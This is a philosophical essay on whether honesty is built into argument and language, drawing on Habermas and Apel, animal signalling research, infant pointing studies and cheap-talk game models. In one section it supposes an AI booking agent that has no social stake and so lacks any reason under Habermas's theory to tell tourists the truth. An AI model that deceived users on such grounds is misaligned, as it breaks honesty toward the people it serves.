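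Habermas also had to answer the charge that he derived morality from rules of discourse that already contained it. He replied that the duty to be truthful in an argument is a duty of arguing, not a moral duty, and that the ban on coercion applies only within the argument. This answers the charge but greatly limits what the norms of argument can require. Viktor could discuss the accident honestly and fairly with the tourist on Monday, then lie to another tourist on Tuesday without contradicting anything he presupposed the day before.

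Apel foresaw this difficulty. In his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr, he answers that people who argue seriously already accept argument as the only way to justify disputed claims anywhere, including claims about how to settle conflicts of interest. So if Viktor wanted to justify Tuesday's lie, he would have to submit it to the same kind of discussion. But he may not want to justify it. Apel also allows that strategic action is sometimes unavoidable. Two disarmament negotiators, for example, may both accept the ethics of discourse in good faith, but neither can know that the other does, and each is responsible for a country's safety. Kettner concedes more than Apel. He thinks that argument contains a real but thin morality, that this morality does not imply we should extend it to the rest of life, and that doing so is one moral outlook among others.

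### Hans Albert's trilemma

The German philosopher Hans Albert, who followed Karl Popper in holding that all knowledge is fallible, objected that nobody can give an ultimate justification of anything. Anyone who tries must either keep giving reasons for their reasons forever, argue in a circle by using the conclusion as a reason, or stop at some principle and refuse to justify it, which is dogmatism.

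Apel accepts that this trilemma is inescapable for anyone who justifies a claim by deriving it from something else, but he denies that all justification works this way. He holds that people can also reflect on what they are doing as they argue, and notice that they cannot dispute the norms of argument without using them. Any attempt to prove these norms will be circular, but Apel takes the circularity as a sign that nobody can argue without relying on them.

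This answer works well against someone who doubts the law of non-contradiction, since a person who allowed contradictions could not disagree with anyone. It works less well against someone who doubts equal rights. Even if everyone who argues must accept some norms, philosophers can be wrong about which ones, and Apel's longer list seems to be an example of that mistake.

A further problem, which Kettner connects with the philosopher Barry Stroud's criticism of transcendental arguments, is that a norm may not be valid just because people have to acknowledge it in order to argue. It may be a useful illusion that they cannot avoid. Kettner replies that a norm's validity consists in what arguers establish together, so if they cannot even doubt the norm without acknowledging it, there is nothing left for them to be wrong about. This reply works if that theory of validity is right, but the theory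 is controversial, so not every arguer has to accept a foundation that depends on it.

Albert's objection hardly affects Habermas's version, which claims no ultimate foundation and allows for mistakes.

### The sceptic who refuses to argue

Both philosophers begin with people who argue, so a sceptic can avoid performative contradictions by saying nothing. Habermas responded to this case in 1983, and *On The Validity of Normative Life* (Epoché Magazine, 2023), an essay defending his ethics, quotes his answer at length. Habermas admits that the sceptic can reject morality, but insists that the sceptic cannot leave the way of life he grew up in, where other people keep talking to him and he has to keep responding with a yes or a no. The sceptic can choose strategic over communicative action in individual cases, but not permanently. Habermas writes that a lasting withdrawal would mean "regressing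 to the monadic isolation of strategic action, or schizophrenia and suicide".

This is believable about people who cut themselves off from everyone, but it does not establish much about Viktor, who has no wish to withdraw. He can be frank with his wife, keep his promises to his friends, argue honestly about football and still lie to tourists. Habermas's reply shows that a person needs some communicative relationships, but not which people he needs to have them with.

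It also changes the kind of reason given to the sceptic. Apel wanted to show that the sceptic is irrational, whereas Habermas warns him that he will come to harm. Epoché Magazine goes further, predicting that a thoroughgoing sceptic would have no friends and might end up in prison. These are good reasons to behave well, but a strategist can act on them too.

### Why be an arguer at all?

In 2006, the philosopher David Enoch published an objection to deriving norms from what it is to be an agent. The objection applies to people who talk as well as to those who keep silent. If being an agent requires having a certain aim, someone who lacks that aim can admit to being a "shmagent", who does nearly everything agents do but without the aim. Enoch asks why a shmagent should care about becoming an agent.

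The same move works against Apel. Suppose arguing requires trying to find out with others which reasons are good. When Viktor talks to customers, he offers reasons, answers objections and sometimes admits a mistake, but only to rent out huts. If this isn't arguing, he can call it "shmarguing" and carry on.

Kettner answers that Viktor would lose his claim to be respected as an equal partner in argument. And if argument in general turned into shmarguing, everyone would lose the one impartial way of settling disputed claims. Kettner grants that a person might be willing to accept this loss, but says that nobody could have a good reason to find it acceptable.

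Neither loss has to trouble Viktor. He loses his standing only with people who see through him, and his shmarguing, like his lies, hardly affects the general practice. Kettner uses "good reasons" to mean reasons that could convince everyone in an honest argument. Viktor has a different kind of reason, that he wants the money. Anyone who insists that this doesn't count is assuming that Viktor already accepts the standard he is asking about.

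Apel has a better reply. Anyone who seriously asks "Why should I care?" is asking for a reason, and so has started to argue. This applies to a philosopher who raises the question in a seminar, but Viktor does not have to raise it. Other people who do care about good reasons can ask on his behalf whether Apel's argument gives him any motive to stop what he is doing, and they can conclude, without contradicting themselves, that it does not.

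### A speaker that does not need other people

Now suppose that Viktor hands his bookings to an AI agent, which answers tourists' questions about the ice. Assume for the sake of argument that it can make claims. It has no friends to lose and does not suffer if nobody speaks to it for a year. Its sense of who it is does not come from the people who talk to it.

None of this would matter on Apel's version, because his argument concerns what arguing is. Kettner says explicitly that the necessary presuppositions of arguing hold in every possible world where such argument exists. If the agent truly argues with a tourist about the ice, the norms apply to it as they do to her. But "truly" is ambiguous. If it means that a speaker sincerely wants the better reasons to prevail, then the norms cover all true arguers, but an agent built to fill huts may not be one. If it means only that a speaker produces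 reasons and responds to objections, then the agent qualifies, but so does Viktor, who does both every day without treating his customers as equals. Apel's conclusion needs a single meaning that includes everyone who argues in this second sense and still has the moral content of the first.

Habermas's version fits the agent less well. He relies on the fact that people become individuals by growing up among others and cannot stay sane for long outside relations of mutual understanding. Neither condition holds for the agent as described, so his reply to the silent sceptic gives it no reason to deal honestly with anyone. Habermas admits that moral insight only weakly motivates action even in people. They suffer from a bad conscience when they act against their better judgment, but other motives often outweigh it, and an agent without a conscience would lack even this weak restraint.

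Alexy's first rule lets anyone who can speak and act take part in argument, and Habermas likewise includes every such subject who has something relevant to contribute. He doesn't require that the participant was once a child or needs company. So if the agent can speak and act in the sense he intends, people who argue about the ice would have to let it take part and listen to its reasons, but his theory would not explain why the agent should listen to theirs.

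## Animal signals as manipulation and the cooperative origins of human speech

Biologists and psychologists have studied animal signals and infants who point before they can talk to find out whether honest or deceptive speech came first. Some think that signals began as ways to manipulate others, which would make Viktor's assurances about the ice a recent example of a very old practice. Others trace human language to people helping one another.

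### Signals as manipulation

Researchers who studied animal behaviour long assumed that signals exist to pass on information, for the good of both sender and receiver or even of the species. By the 1970s most biologists had concluded that natural selection rarely favours a trait just because it helps a group. That made honest signals between rivals puzzling, since an animal can often gain by misleading a rival.

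In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs defined animal communication as behaviour that selection has shaped to change another animal's behaviour to the signaller's advantage (Cronk 1994, *Evolutionary Theories of Morality and the Manipulative Use of Signals*). Their definition leaves open whether the other animal benefits. Dawkins's favourite example was the male cricket, which cannot drag a female across a field but can sing to make her use her own muscles to come to him.

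Critics complained that this made receivers look like dupes, and in *Animal signals* Krebs and Dawkins (1984) gave receivers an active part as "mind-readers", animals that predict what others will do. A dog that notices a rival's lips drawing back can retreat before the bite. But once dogs retreat from bared teeth, a dog that is not ready to fight can bare its teeth to drive a rival away. An animal that predicts others can therefore be exploited, because its attention to cues gives a manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system".

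The result is an arms race in which selection favours receivers that resist misleading signals, then signallers that can overcome that resistance, and so on. Krebs and Dawkins predicted that signals would become loud and repetitive where interests conflict, like a revivalist preacher's sermon. Where interests coincide, they expected signals to stay quiet and take little effort, like the glance a couple exchange at a dinner party when they agree to go home.

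Fork-tailed drongos, African birds that steal food by raising false alarms, show a small part of such a race. National Geographic (2014) describes playback tests in which pied babblers, one of their victims, stopped reacting after hearing the same type of alarm three times, but fled if the third alarm was a new type. Researchers then followed 42 drongos and recorded 151 occasions when a bird tried repeatedly to rob the same target. The drongo switched to a different call on 74 of those occasions.

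Cronk extends the approach to human moral talk. A beggar who calls a stranger "brother" and a politician who speaks of the fatherland both use the language of kinship to get help from people who are not kin. This is awkward for Habermas's theory, because moral claims are his main example of speech that binds people by reasons.

But manipulation in this biological sense covers much more than strategic action. It includes truthful signals and does not depend on the signaller's intentions. Suppose Mara warns Jonas only out of concern for him, and such concern spread among her ancestors because the people they warned later helped them. Her warning then counts as manipulation for Dawkins and Krebs and as communicative action for Habermas, because the reason a disposition spread need not be the motive of the people who have it.

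### What keeps signals reliable

Receivers can stop responding, and a signal that nobody responds to is useless to the signaller. Beecher (2021), in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, argues that receivers therefore manipulate signallers in turn, by responding only to signals that benefit them. He quotes John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who define a signal as something that evolved because it alters the behaviour of others, and that works because the receiver's response has also evolved. If responding usually harmed receivers, selection would remove the response. Noble, in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, tested Krebs and Dawkins's ideas in formal models and found that signalling evolved only where both parties benefited.

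Some signals are hard to fake. Larger toads have deeper voices, so a small male cannot easily croak like a big one. Amotz Zahavi proposed a more general mechanism, the handicap principle, in which a signal is reliable because producing it uses up resources. Suppose a long roar drives off a rival, a benefit worth ten units of energy to a stag, but roaring uses four units if he is healthy and twelve if he is sick. A healthy stag gains six units by roaring, but a sick one would lose two, so he keeps quiet and rivals can take a long roar as evidence of health.

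Alan Grafen's mathematical models of 1990 persuaded many biologists that Zahavi was right, but Penn and Számadó (2020), in *The Handicap Principle*, call the principle erroneous. The stag example illustrates the error. If the healthy stag lost nothing by roaring, the sick stag would still lose two units by imitating him, and the roar would be just as reliable. The roar is reliable because a cheat loses more than he gains. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, a 2023 paper, reaches this conclusion for signalling games in general, and its models include honest signals that are free or even beneficial to produce.

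Neither version explains much about speech, because saying "the ice is thick" takes the same effort whether or not it is true. A liar may suffer later if people find out and stop trusting him, but that depends on how they treat liars, not on the effort of speaking. When signals take so little effort, their reliability has to come mostly from shared interests or from what receivers know about the signaller.

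### Siberian jays and false hawk alarms

Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, studied Siberian jays, which use such knowledge. The jays live in small groups, and each group defends a territory where its members hide food for the winter. When a jay finds a perched hawk, it gives a particular call. Neighbours who enter the territory sometimes give the same call when there is no hawk, to get at the food.

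The researchers put pig fat on a feeder in a Swedish forest, waited until a breeding bird was feeding alone, and played recorded hawk calls from a loudspeaker a few metres away. In one experiment, 12 birds each heard a jay they had lived with two to five years earlier and a stranger from at least six kilometres away. In another, which used 28 pairs of neighbours, birds heard a neighbour and a stranger. The table gives the average times in seconds.

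| Call played | Time until the bird left | Time until it came back |
|---|---|---|
| Former group member | 0.3 | 437 |
| Stranger (same experiment) | 9.2 | 184 |
| Neighbour | 20.1 | 193 |
| Stranger (same experiment) | 15.2 | 132 |
| No call | 45.1 | 68 |

Cunha and Griesser conclude that jays trust other jays they have cooperated with. Familiarity doesn't explain the pattern, since jays meet their neighbours about once a day and had not met the former group members for years. Past deception doesn't explain it either, because the strangers had never deceived any bird in the test, yet the birds treated them much like neighbours. The first experiment was small, and the birds may have been responding to a resemblance between the calls of jays that once lived together. They also left sooner after a neighbour's call than when they heard nothing, so they had not dismissed the call altogether.

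The jays have good reason for doubt. The researchers observed a false alarm about every fifth day, but jays met a perched hawk only about once in eight and a half months, or roughly fifty false alarms for each hawk. The deception still persists, perhaps because of the young. In an earlier experiment, breeders feeding alongside juveniles fled at once even when the call came from a stranger. Juveniles probably learn what the call means by watching adults respond, so an adult with young beside it needs to respond to strangers' calls too.

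Cunha and Griesser suggest that human language needs similar protection. Beecher goes further, arguing that language requires nearly identical interests between signaller and receiver and a pressing need to cooperate in many different activities. He uses this to explain why no wild animal has even a simple language, although a captive bonobo could follow new spoken requests such as putting pine needles in the refrigerator. Honeybee workers share interests because they are sterile sisters feeding the same family, but their brains may not be capable of language. Human ancestors who were not close relatives depended on each other to hunt, gather food and raise children. Calling their interests "nearly identical" seems too strong, since they also competed for mates and rank, but some interdependence of this kind would explain why they listened to one another at all.

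### Infants who point to help

The psychologist Michael Tomasello starts from this interdependence. He and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig compared young children with great apes. He thinks human communication began with pointing and pantomime among people who were already doing things together, and that spoken conventions came later. Jacobs, in a review of Tomasello's book on the subject, summarizes the claim that conventional language is possible only for those who already have natural gestures and the "shared intentionality" behind them. Shared intentionality is the capacity to form joint goals and attend to things together, with each person aware that the other is doing so.

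Pointing relies on a good deal of shared understanding. If Mara and Jonas are about to walk across a frozen lake and Mara points at it, she might mean the colour of the ice, a bird or the far shore. Jonas understands that she means a dark patch because they both know they are about to cross and he assumes that she is trying to be helpful. In Tomasello's view, this assumption of helpfulness is the main thing apes lack. They gesture to get others to do things, whereas people also gesture to inform others and to share an interest in something.

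Ulf Liszkowski, Tomasello and colleagues looked for these motives in infants who could barely speak. In a 2004 experiment, 12-month-olds pointed at interesting things that appeared, and an adult responded in one of several ways. When she looked back and forth between the event and the child and showed interest, infants kept pointing from trial to trial. When she looked only at the event, or smiled only at the child, they pointed on fewer trials but repeated the gesture more within a trial, as if it had not yet worked. This suggests that they wanted her to attend to the event with them, not just to attend to them.

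In 2008 the group tested whether infants of the same age point to supply information that someone lacks. Objects fell out of sight, and an adult saw some of them fall but not others. When she searched, infants pointed more often to objects she had not seen fall. An infant who only wanted the object, or found it exciting, would have had no reason to point more often in one case than in the other.

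Children also use other people's pointing early. In 2005 Tanya Behne, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello had an adult hide a toy in one of two containers and then point or look meaningfully at the right one. The sixty children were 14, 18 and 24 months old, and all three age groups used both cues to find the toy.

Apes have trouble using a human's pointing to find hidden food, and Brian Hare and Tomasello found in 2004 that the difficulty depends on the other party's motive. Chimpanzees did better when a competitor was reaching for the food than when a cooperative human was indicating where it was. They can evidently work out what someone is reaching for. Tomasello infers that they fail with pointing because they do not expect anyone to help them by telling them where food is. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105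 children aged two and a half. Children and chimpanzees both solved about 68 per cent of the problems about space, quantity and cause. On the social problems, which included understanding pointing, the children solved about 74 per cent and the apes about half as many.

### Rival readings of the experiments

David Leavens and other critics object that these comparisons confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing and test conditions. The children had grown up with people pointing things out to them and sat in the same room as the experimenter, while the apes often came from institutions and watched through a barrier. Heidi Lyn and colleagues reported in 2010 that apes raised in close, language-rich contact with humans understood pointing much better than apes with a standard captive upbringing. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call found in 2009 that apes also did better when the containers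 stood far apart. These results make it unsafe to say that apes cannot understand helpful pointing, but they don't explain why wild apes point so rarely.

Informing others may not be unique to humans. In a 2012 study, Catherine Crockford and colleagues put model snakes in the path of wild chimpanzees in Uganda. The chimpanzees were more likely to give alarm calls when their companions had not yet seen the snake.

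Researchers also dispute the infants' motives. Victoria Southgate and colleagues suggested in 2007 that infants point to learn from adults rather than to help them. Katarina Begus and Southgate later found that 16-month-olds pointed more for an adult who had shown she was knowledgeable than for one who had named familiar objects wrongly. A desire to learn explains why infants point at a puppet and look round, but it fits the 2008 experiment poorly, because an infant who points out a dropped object to someone searching for it learns nothing. Infants probably point both to learn and to help.

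Another objection concerns whether cooperation or communication came first. Tomasello holds that communication originated in cooperation. *Gricean Communication, Joint Action, and the Evolution of Cooperation* reverses this order, arguing that communication could have helped human ancestors to act together. If that is right, intentional communication did not need a cooperative way of life to begin, although it may have needed one to develop into language.

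### Vigilance, argument and thought

Members of a helpful species are easy to cheat. In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues addressed this problem using the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental abilities people use to guard against misinformation from others. Some of these abilities assess the source. For example, Jonas asks himself whether Mara knows about ice and wishes him well. Others assess the content, by comparing what she says with what he already believes. Sperber and colleagues distinguish understanding a statement from accepting it. A hearer has to treat the speaker's words as relevant to interpret them, but may still reject what they convey.

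On this account, people can trust each other because they are vigilant, much as pedestrians on a busy pavement walk confidently because everyone watches where they are going. Habermas puts trust first and treats suspicion as a response to its abuse. Sperber's view that vigilance comes first seems more plausible when people's interests differ, and the jays' behaviour fits it.

Vigilance can prevent honest speakers from passing on something true and useful, because hearers may not trust them enough to believe it. Hugo Mercier and Sperber argued in 2011 that reasoning evolved to solve this problem. The speaker gives reasons, which the hearer can judge without having to trust the speaker. If so, people should be biased when they produce arguments, since they want to convince, and more demanding when they assess other people's arguments.

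In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or E alone. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9 per cent of students working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six who talked it over. Mercier and Sperber take such results to show that people reason best when they argue. The puzzle is a favourable case for argument because anyone can check the answer once somebody explains it, which isn't true of disputes about who should get the best fishing places.

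Habermas regards the exchange of reasons as the centre of communicative action. Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory holds that this exchange originated in attempts to persuade. But persuading by argument benefits the speaker only if hearers respond more readily to good reasons than to bad ones. Mercier and Sperber can therefore explain why reasons move people without assuming that the person offering them aims at mutual understanding.

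Reboul (2015), in *Why language really is not a communication system*, doubts that language evolved for communication. Speakers can combine words without limit and talk about things that are absent or imaginary. These abilities are very useful for thinking but odd in a communication system, because wary receivers do better with signals they can check on the spot. Reboul proposes that language began as a medium of thought and that people only later used it to communicate, which would make honest and deceptive speech both secondary uses. The proposal is hard to test because private thought leaves no fossil evidence, but it shows that much of the dispute between manipulation and cooperation depends on the shared assumption that language evolved for communication.

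### Habermas on Tomasello

Habermas welcomed Tomasello's research, and in December 2009 he gave the speech in Tomasello's honour when Tomasello received Stuttgart's Hegel Prize. Rehberg reports in *Sonderstellung oder ökologische Nische?* that Habermas called Tomasello a philosopher by the kind of question he asks, though not by discipline, and linked him with a German tradition that had wanted to reconcile Kant with Darwin. Rehberg notes that one could accuse Tomasello of overrating people's orientation to the common good and underrating the influence of language.

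Habermas was drawn to the structure of pointing. In *Kommunikative Vernunft*, an interview with Krüger and Demmerling (2016), he says his own theory starts from a three-part relation, in which people reach an understanding with one another about something in the world. He finds the same relation when a mother draws her eleven-month-old's attention to an object. Maidan, reviewing the first volume of *Also a History of Philosophy*, quotes Habermas's claim that culture could replace genes as a means of transmission only because speaker and addressee can share intentions directed at something they both perceive.

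In his account of meaning, Habermas also concluded that a speaker aims from the start at the hearer's acceptance. He argued that people who have to act together need more than to let each other know what they think or want. Mara, for example, needs Jonas to accept that the ice is thin, since otherwise he will walk on and their plan will fail. This is a reasonable account of why acceptance matters to cooperators, but it goes beyond the experiments. The infant who points to a fallen object wants the adult to find it, and nothing in her behaviour shows that she is ready to defend a claim.

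Habermas thought that cooperation, as Tomasello described it, could explain how people came to state facts, announce intentions and make requests, but not how they came to have obligations. A request from Mara gives Jonas a reason to act if he shares her goal or wants to please her, whereas a command or a promise binds him even if he does neither. Habermas looked for the source of this binding force in ritual, which he saw, following the sociologist Émile Durkheim, as the origin of social solidarity. He conjectured that grammatical language developed out of everyday gestures and only later, through myth, took over the obligations that ritual had created.

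This considerably revised Habermas's 1981 view, which traced the binding force of all validity claims to the sacred. By 2012 he considered that rash, and held that claims to truth and sincerity belong to language itself, while claims to normative rightness entered it from elsewhere. He admitted that the ritual hypothesis was speculative. If it is correct, the cooperative origin of language supports only the weak form of communicative action, and Habermas had to look elsewhere for the basis of the strong form.

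### What an order of events can show

If Tomasello is right that people informed each other helpfully before anyone lied in words, the historical version of the parasitism thesis would be true of the species, although deception by other means is far older than speech. But that would not make strategic speech a lesser use of language today, just as flight is not a misuse of feathers even though feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew.

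The manipulation view does not refute Habermas either, since the biologists who put strategy first have in effect found evidence that deception depends collectively on honesty. Among jays, for example, an intruder's false hawk call works because other jays give true ones. But jays do not give each other reasons or ask for them. The same dependence would hold for any signals that receivers are free to ignore, so it is too general to show that language is built for reasoned agreement.

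The evidence from evolution is more informative about motives. It suggests that most people probably have some inclination to share information for the listener's benefit, especially with people they cooperate with, and that they are also wary about who is speaking. This inclination could explain why Viktor is frank with his wife and lies to tourists.

A language model has no such history. It learned from what helpful and wary people wrote, but it never had to share food with them, and it has no ancestors that survived because a companion warned them of a predator. Pretraining also does not repeat the order in which honest and deceptive speech arose among humans, whatever that order was. Developers usually shuffle the texts, so a model may process deceptive ones before honest ones.

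## What self-interested speakers can tell each other

Game theorists study whether language could survive among speakers who care only about results, a question that even a complete history of how language began would not settle. In their models, everyone talks the way Viktor talks to tourists. This is called cheap talk, meaning that a message costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and makes a claim the hearer cannot check.

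### Lewis's signalling games

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used a simple kind of game to explain how signals could acquire meanings without prior agreement. In one such game, Mara can see whether the ice is thin or thick, but Jonas can't. She raises a red or blue flag, and he either goes out on the ice or stays ashore. Each of them wins a point if he goes out when the ice is thick or stays ashore when it is thin. Otherwise, neither wins a point.

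If Mara raises red for thin ice and blue for thick, and Jonas stays ashore on red, neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Game theorists call such a combination an equilibrium. On Lewis's account, red now means that the ice is thin, simply because each expects the other to treat it that way. The opposite code would work just as well, and they may end up with either one by accident.

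They could also get stuck in a babbling equilibrium, which exists in every cheap-talk game. Here, Mara raises flags at random and Jonas ignores them. He has no reason to look at flags that carry no information, and since he isn't looking, she has no reason to choose them carefully.

### How much a biased speaker can reveal

Mara and Jonas want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a job applicant called Sally to show what happens when interests diverge. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and her employer wants to put her in a demanding job only if it is high. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer believes her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it even with low ability, she will claim high ability either way. Her claim then carries no information, so the only equilibrium is babbling, in which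 the employer ignores what she says.

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens between these extremes. Viktor fits their model if he charges more for huts further from the shore. Let ω be the distance to which the ice is safe this morning, from 0 at the shore to 1 at the far side, with every value equally likely. Viktor knows ω, but the tourist doesn't. She chooses a, how far out to go. The best fishing is at the edge of the safe ice, so her payoff is −(a − ω)². Viktor wants her to go a little further, but not much further, because accidents are bad for business, so his payoff is −(a − ω − b)². Both of them know his bias, b.

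Viktor cannot credibly give her an exact figure. If she believed his figures, he would add b to the true one. If she subtracted b to correct for this, he would add 2b. But as Farrell and Rabin explain, vague statements can be credible. If she will believe only a few broad statements, even the smallest exaggeration available to him may raise her estimate by more than he wants.

Suppose he tells her only which of several intervals contains ω, where the boundaries are 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. If she hears that ω lies between t_(j−1) and t_j, her best choice is the midpoint, a_j = (t_(j−1) + t_j)/2.

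When ω falls exactly on a boundary, Viktor must be indifferent between the messages on either side of it. If he preferred one of them, he would also prefer it for values just across the boundary, and would misreport those. At the boundary t_j he would like the tourist to go to t_j + b. Since he dislikes overshooting and undershooting equally, this point must lie halfway between the two distances she might choose:

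t_j + b = (a_j + a_(j+1))/2 = (t_(j−1) + 2t_j + t_(j+1))/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t_(j+1) − t_j = (t_j − t_(j−1)) + 4b

So each interval is 4b longer than the one before it.

With a bias of 0.12, each interval is 0.48 longer than the last. Two intervals, of lengths x and x + 0.48, add up to 1 only when x = 0.26. Viktor can therefore credibly say "below 0.26" or "above 0.26" but nothing more precise. The tourist goes to 0.13 if he says "below" and to 0.63 if he says "above". If the ice is safe to 0.20, Viktor would like her at 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so he truthfully says "below". If the ice is safe to 0.30, he would like her at 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so he truthfully says "above". A third interval would not fit, because the three lengths would add up to at least 1.44.

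In general, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of b = 0.01 allows up to seven intervals. Two intervals require a bias below 0.25, so if Viktor wants the tourist to go at least a quarter of the lake further out than is safe, the only equilibrium is babbling.

Nobody is fooled in these equilibria. Viktor's statements are vague but true, and the tourist allows for his motives. The vagueness still leaves both of them worse off, as their average losses at a bias of 0.12 show.

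| What Viktor tells her | Tourist's average loss | Viktor's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact truth, which she believes | 0 | 0.0144 |
| "Below 0.26" or "above 0.26" | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Nothing useful | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

Viktor would do best if he could commit to telling the exact truth and she knew he had. He therefore has a selfish reason to want a norm of honesty that constrains him. But having that reason doesn't make him honest, because each morning he would still gain by adding a little to the figure she was ready to believe.

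### Heath's case against a purely strategic language

Joseph Heath used results like these to argue against reducing speech to strategy, first in *Is Language a Game?* (1996) and then in his book *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* (2001). In a review of the book, Neblo (2003) explains that Heath wanted to defend Habermas's claim that speech acts are unintelligible from a purely strategic standpoint. He did so without the doubtful parts of Austin's theory, using only assumptions that game theorists accept.

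Heath's conclusion that speakers with opposed interests end up babbling holds only where the conflict is severe. As Wright summarizes the argument in another review titled *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, each speaker gains by using terms inconsistently so that the other learns nothing. But Viktor can tell the tourist something useful as long as his bias stays below 0.25, even though they disagree about how far out she should go.

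Vesperoni (2010), in *Essay on “Is Language a Game?” by Joseph Heath*, brings out a better version, which distinguishes meaning from credibility. When a poker player announces that she has two aces, the others may not believe her, but they know exactly what she has claimed. In Lewis's game, a flag that carries no information also has no meaning, so a theory that derives meaning entirely from equilibrium cannot explain how people understand claims they disbelieve.

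The poker players surely learned the word "ace" where they had no reason to mislead each other, and brought its meaning to the table. But the payoffs at the table don't explain why they keep using the word in the old way, so something besides calculating advantage in that game must keep its meaning fixed.

Heath thinks this is a norm. According to Vesperoni, Heath reverses Habermas's order of explanation. Habermas held that people can bind themselves by what they say because language is meaningful, whereas Heath holds that language is meaningful because people already follow norms, and that communicative action is one kind of norm-governed action. Wright adds that Heath traces people's readiness to follow norms to an upbringing backed by sanctions. Neblo objects that Heath describes this upbringing too narrowly. Heath thinks it instils only a general readiness to put norms first, but research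 on child development shows that it also instils particular norms. Sanctions then enforce those norms directly, and people may obey partly out of fear.

Heath is right that payoffs in a single conversation cannot explain meaning. But that doesn't show that a norm is needed to explain it, since a habit of using words as other people use them would be enough. A speaker with this habit would still use "thin" to mean thin, even if he felt no obligation to tell the truth or to defend what he said.

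### Choosing among equilibria

Even where useful talk is possible, people may instead babble, sending messages that carry no information, or use a reversed code, in which messages swap their usual meanings. Payoffs alone often do not determine which of the three they will settle on. James Johnson argued in 1993 that game theorists need something like Habermas's communicative reason to explain how people choose.

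Farrell and Rabin concede that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, if her employer understood the code. But they argue that in practice people start with the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They call it absurd for people who share a language and have common interests to ignore each other.

Joseph Farrell made this idea precise in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). A neologism is a message that nobody sends in a given equilibrium. Suppose Sally sends one, claiming to belong to a certain group, such as people of high ability. Her employer should believe her if exactly the members of that group would gain by being believed. An equilibrium is "neologism-proof" if it has no neologism that he should believe. When Sally and her employer want the same thing, babbling fails this test, because if Sally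 is able, she can tell him and he should believe her.

Ordinary meaning can also prevent communication. In another example from Farrell and Rabin, Sally knows which of two tasks needs doing, but will get a higher salary if her employer hires her before learning which one it is. In one equilibrium she reveals the task, but this equilibrium exists only if the employer interprets everything she might say, even "I won't tell you", as naming one task or the other. If he takes that remark in its ordinary sense, she can keep the task secret to get the higher salary.

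Farrell's test applies only to people who already share a language, so it doesn't explain where meaning comes from. In some games, including Viktor's, no equilibrium passes it. When he says "above 0.26", the tourist goes to 0.63. If he said "above 0.59" and she believed him, she would go to about 0.80. He prefers 0.80 to 0.63 only when ω is above about 0.59, so she should believe him. But once she does, she will infer from "above 0.26" that ω is probably below 0.59 and stop going to 0.63, so the old equilibrium no longer holds. The message "above 0.51" undermines the babbling equilibrium in a similar way, and the game has no equilibria besides these two.

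According to Vesperoni, Heath concluded from such games that strategic reasoning cannot account for communication even when words already have meanings. This conclusion relies heavily on one test, and people might communicate usefully without ever settling into an equilibrium that passes it. There is also some evidence that people reason as Farrell supposed. In *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, Lai and Lim (2018) found that subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. Senders departed from an equilibrium when a neologism would be credible, and receivers seemed to understand why.

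*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) proposes a way to choose among equilibria without relying on literal meaning. On hearing a message, the receiver asks which equilibrium the sender would want to be playing. She assumes that senders who would do better in a rival equilibrium switch to it first. Their departure changes what she can infer from the old messages, which may give the remaining senders a reason to switch too. If everyone who would send the received message in the rival equilibrium switches, she should interpret it as part of that equilibrium. The method picks a single outcome in many signalling games and can also choose among cheap-talk equilibria, but it sometimes cycles without settling on one.

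Zeng's method narrows the gap that Johnson identified. It compares equilibria by how well the sender does in each, so it could help Mara and Jonas avoid babbling, but not decide whether red or blue should stand for thin ice. They could settle that by precedent, as drivers settle which side of the road to use. Following precedent demands much less than communicative reason does, because nobody has to justify the precedent.

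### Shared interests and repeated dealings

Defenders of the strategic account can reply that most talk doesn't need a norm of honesty, because people's interests overlap and they expect to meet again.

Farrell and Rabin ask whether a speaker would want the hearer to believe a statement of intention only if it were true, and whether the speaker would have a reason to carry it out if the hearer believed it. When Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to, and they want to eat together, the answer to both questions is yes. Two partners are in a prisoner's dilemma if each gains by slacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both worked hard. A promise to work hard then fails both tests, because each partner wants the other to believe it whether or not it is true, and neither has a reason to keep it.

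In a harder case, two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter who announces that she will hunt stag has a reason to do so if her partner believes her. But she would also want him to believe her if she planned to hunt rabbits, since she would then get 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that her announcement isn't credible. Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would still help the two hunters.

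Honesty can be more profitable than lying when people deal with each other repeatedly, even if it would not be in a single meeting. Suppose Viktor earns 10 from each visit by a customer who trusts him and 4 from each visit by one who doesn't. Lying to a customer earns him an extra 5 once, but she never trusts him again. A regular who returns after each visit with probability 0.8 will make four more visits on average, so lying to her costs him 24 in future earnings. A tourist who returns with probability 0.1 will make only about 0.1 more visits on average, so lying to her costs him less than 1. Viktor is therefore honest with the regular and lies to the tourist, and no norm influences either decision.

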